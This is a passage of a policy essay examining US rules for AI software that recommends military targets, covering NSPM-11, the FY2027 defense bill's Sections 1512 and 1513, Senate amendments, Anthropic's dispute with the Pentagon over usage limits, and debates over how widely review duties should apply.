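National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, orders an update to the directive within 90 days and requires the Pentagon to review it every year after that. The memorandum gives few details beyond the update's aims, which are to account for fast-changing AI and ensure that the systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon could meet those aims whether or not the new version addresses target lists. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. No new text has been published, so nobody outside the government can tell what direction that change would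 take.

A separate order in NSPM-11 may matter more for advisory software. It required the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the president's budget office to issue a policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days. That legal term covers computer systems used for intelligence, commanding forces and other military missions, so it should include Maven. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the policy would also apply to intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon, and it would apply whether or not a target list counts as part of a weapon.

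The memorandum says this policy should follow the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing, impact assessments, trained operators and human oversight when an AI output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. A decision to bomb someone would surely qualify. But the memorandum would allow the drafters to decide that civilian rules are not appropriate for targeting.

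NSPM-11 also repealed National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and its guidance. The main guidance was a governance framework that dealt with advisory AI more directly than Directive 3000.09 does. It prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage or casualties before a strike unless the AI had been rigorously tested for well-defined conditions and was overseen by trained staff, who remained responsible for the estimates. That rule would have covered the estimate of one civilian casualty at the repair yard.

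The framework also had a category of "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks, such as to human rights or safety. Its examples included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, if the result could affect that person's safety or liberty. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the AI in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance and keep monitoring the results, though they could waive some of these requirements. The score for the man who visited the yard would probably have counted as high-impact, but a detector that supplied one of six pieces of evidence might not have been a "principal basis" for any decision.

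For about 19 months the United States had rules, at least on paper, for some of the software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The repeal took effect immediately, but the replacement policy was not due until September 3. It is unclear whether the committee and the budget office met that deadline. Part of the replacement may be secret, because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the change a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require AI to be reliable, controllable and lawful, and it orders training for the people who use it. But its "Accountability" section concerns censorship,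 ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum mentions civilians near a target only in its opening paragraph, which says AI can help minimize harm to them. A replacement modeled on this memorandum could protect Americans' privacy better than it protects those civilians.

### The House bill's wider scope

Most of the proposals in Congress are in the annual defense authorization bill, which sets military policy. The bill for fiscal year 2027 is H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee released their drafts together on May 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

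Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the secretary of defense a year to update the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and on a second group of systems. In the May text, that group is "artificial intelligence-enabled systems intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions", where the decisions are ones "associated with the employment of force". The section then gives examples: "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". (Weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target.)

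This plainly covers target lists and almost every other program in the repair-yard example. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argues that in ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another, but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI program reached its plan.

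The section requires a revision of Directive 3000.09 and whatever other policies "may be appropriate", so the Pentagon could leave advisory software out of the directive and regulate it in a separate document. The magazine describes the section more narrowly, as an order to extend the directive itself to mission planning.

The word "intended" could also exclude programs that influence decisions about force. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship influenced such a decision, but its makers may have intended it for summarizing documents. A definition based on how people use a program would cover such cases better than one based on what the program is for.

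Section 1513 lists the subjects that the Pentagon's new policies would have to cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them. It doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review, for example. The policies would have to sort systems by factors such as their autonomy and the consequences of an error, and then set "appropriate" requirements for testing, approval, audits and human intervention. The committee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation" after changes, but the corresponding line of the bill calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after software, models, data or conditions change. An office under time pressure might use that wording to field a changed system without revalidating it first.

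The section would not require the Pentagon to suspend any current program while it writes the policies, so the military could keep using Maven. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the secretary would have to tell Congress which systems and uses the department had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. This may be the section's most useful requirement, because nobody outside the Pentagon has such a list today.

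By contrast, Section 1512 of the same bill would create a process for putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms, with the goal of doing so within 30 days of their public release. The process would have to comply with existing testing rules. Thirty days is enough to check whether a language model leaks secrets, but it is much less clear whether that is enough time to find out how the model affects a headquarters' target list.

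### What the Senate committee added

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version on June 10. According to Liang, it would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law. It would also clarify that the phrase requires people to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and requires the system to keep records of "target selection data and logic". The committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

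Many of these requirements suit weapons better than software that recommends targets. For example, a fail-safe that returns a drone to manual control has no obvious equivalent in a program that ranks buildings. The record-keeping duty, however, would suit advisory software well. With such records, Central Command could have said whether AI contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Whether the duty applies to a program that never controls a weapon depends on how the final law defines the systems it covers.

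The Senate text would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Section 1501 of the House bill has a similar program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A repository of near misses could have recorded the false report about the Chinese ship, which killed nobody, so that people who weren't there could learn from it. But someone has to recognize that software contributed to an incident before reporting it, and investigators have often not checked whether it did.

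The House text is better on which systems the rules should cover, and the Senate text is better on what those systems should record. A compromise that combined the Senate's scope with the House's open-ended duties would do little to regulate target lists.

Several other bills appeared in the same weeks. The Senate committee's language largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, and it borrows heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each had proposals as well. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of June 2 would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. The committee did not adopt that ban, and its language would prohibit AI only from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, so software could still propose which cities or silos to aim at. Even for nuclear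 weapons, where lawmakers are most cautious, the committee's text would treat advising differently from acting.

### Where the bill stands

On July 14 the Senate voted 50–46 in favor of debating its version, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk. Eight days later the House passed its own bill by 216 to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The obstacles were Senate Democrats' objections to the war with Iran and to the growth in spending, not the AI provisions. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure, which President Trump wanted before he would sign any other legislation, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

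The two chambers had not settled their differences by autumn. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put strong AI limits into the final act. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had enacted the bill. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, often in December, so a late agreement would be normal. If this Congress ends on January 3 without one, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

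A law would last longer than the alternatives. President Trump ended the 2024 guidance with one sentence of a memorandum, whereas repealing section 1513 would take another act of Congress. A bad definition in a law would also be harder to correct, because that too would take an act of Congress. Section 1513 reduces the risk of a bad definition by leaving the details to the Pentagon, but as a result it guarantees little.

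### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits by contract

In a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. These terms let the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policy prohibits it.

Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of Maven, refused to lift its ban on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he did not oppose such weapons in principle, but that current models were not reliable enough. He offered to work with the Pentagon to improve them. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because AI could assemble scattered data, much of which the government can buy legally, into a detailed picture of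 anyone's life.

Pentagon officials replied that they did not intend to do either thing and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected in principle to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out, and said commanders could not risk a dispute with a supplier during an operation.

On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued in March. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

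Both sides had a reasonable point. Elected governments are accountable for wars in a way that companies are not, and generals need to know that a tool will keep working. But suppliers often know better than their customers where a product fails, and it is prudent to refuse to sell it for a job it does badly. The case for treating the company as a security risk because it refused seems weaker, since the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

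Neither of Anthropic's limits restricted targeting advice, so the Pentagon could have accepted both without changing its target lists. The limit on weapons applied only when software both selected and engaged targets with no person involved, which is nearly how Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon. Amodei had listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses Anthropic already supported. The day after Trump's order, American forces reportedly used Claude inside Maven in the first strikes on Iran. An officer who approved a target list that Claude had helped put in order would have broken neither limit.

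A company could write a limit that did cover target lists, for example by requiring a second source for every target. But it would struggle to enforce the limit, because suppliers usually cannot see what users do on classified networks, and cutting off service in a war could endanger soldiers and civilians. NSPM-11 has since made such limits riskier for suppliers. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system on which forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The order extends to subcontractors, which matters because Claude reached Maven through Palantir. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

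Contract terms that the military itself writes, such as a duty to disclose error rates, face none of these problems. NSPM-11 does not prevent them, and they need no new law. However, they depend on the military wanting this information.

### Maps, spreadsheets and distance from the strike

The first argument against extending the rules is that a wide definition could cover too much. Section 1513 covers only systems that use AI, so it leaves out paper maps and ordinary spreadsheets. But "operational planning" could include software that forecasts clouds over a town or plans fuel deliveries for an air base. If all such software needs a review, testers will spend their time on programs like the fuel planner.

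The best reply is to tie the duties to how closely an output leads to a strike. One way to measure this is to count the times a person will still judge the target on evidence the software did not supply before anyone uses force. The duties should be stricter when fewer of these judgments remain.

| Output | What happens next | Reasonable duties |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of clouds over the town | Planners use it to choose a time | None beyond the usual rules for software |
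| A translation of an intercepted call | An analyst compares it with other intelligence | Keep the original recording |
| A box around two trucks in the yard | An analyst nominates the yard after looking for other evidence | A measured error rate and a log |
| The yard ranked fourth, with a bomb proposed | A commander approves it from a short brief | All of the above, plus trials with real users and a retest after changes |

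This test is based on what a program does for its users, so it would cover a spreadsheet containing AI that an officer uses to score people for attack, but not a sophisticated weather model. Counting evidence is also better than counting approvals, because an army could otherwise escape the strictest duties by adding two officers who each approve whatever the last one approved.

By this measure, a serious error can be close to a strike even if it started long before. The label on the school in Minab was years out of date when the missiles hit, but it still counts as close because nobody who handled it afterward seems to have brought fresh evidence of what the building was. The main difficulty is that a program office would have to know how its users really work. It has an incentive to describe them as more careful than they are, so logs and trials would have to support its answer.

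### Delay, and whether existing law is enough

Reviews take time, and people can die when a useful tool is delayed. If a campaign struck 340 targets a day, 4 percent of them wrongly, and a new program would cut that share to 2 percent, holding the program back for 30 days would mean about 200 more wrong strikes. But if the program would instead raise the share to 6 percent, releasing it untested would cause about 200 more wrong strikes in the same period. The program's makers would promise an improvement in either case, so only a test can show which effect it would have.

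The Pentagon could keep the delay short by allowing limited use while testing continues, since Section 1513 already provides for conditional approval. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He thinks the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. An annual review of the rules, like the one NSPM-11 orders for the directive, would help.

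Official approval could also make users less careful, as the description "extensively tested" seemed to do with the West Point cadets. That is a reason to show analysts how often a program is wrong in conditions like theirs, instead of telling them it was approved.

Opponents can also argue that the law of war already forbids attacking civilians and requires feasible checks, whoever or whatever proposed the target, so another policy would add rules without giving civilians more protection. This is a strong argument against new rules about whom an army may attack, but the proposals contain few of those. They mostly concern what an army must know about its software before using it. Humanitarian law forbids reckless attacks, but it has no express rule that an army must measure a program's error rate, log its recommendations or tell anyone that the threshold has changed. Without those records,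 it is often impossible to find out whether the army obeyed existing law.

The existing rules, and the checks on the target list that military doctrine requires, were all in force at the time of the Minab strike. They failed, but that does not prove that another rule would have worked. A general duty to exercise judgment would probably have changed nothing, since the staff thought they were already doing so. A duty to test Maven with planted outdated records might well have revealed that nobody was checking for such records, if the Pentagon still had staff to run the test.
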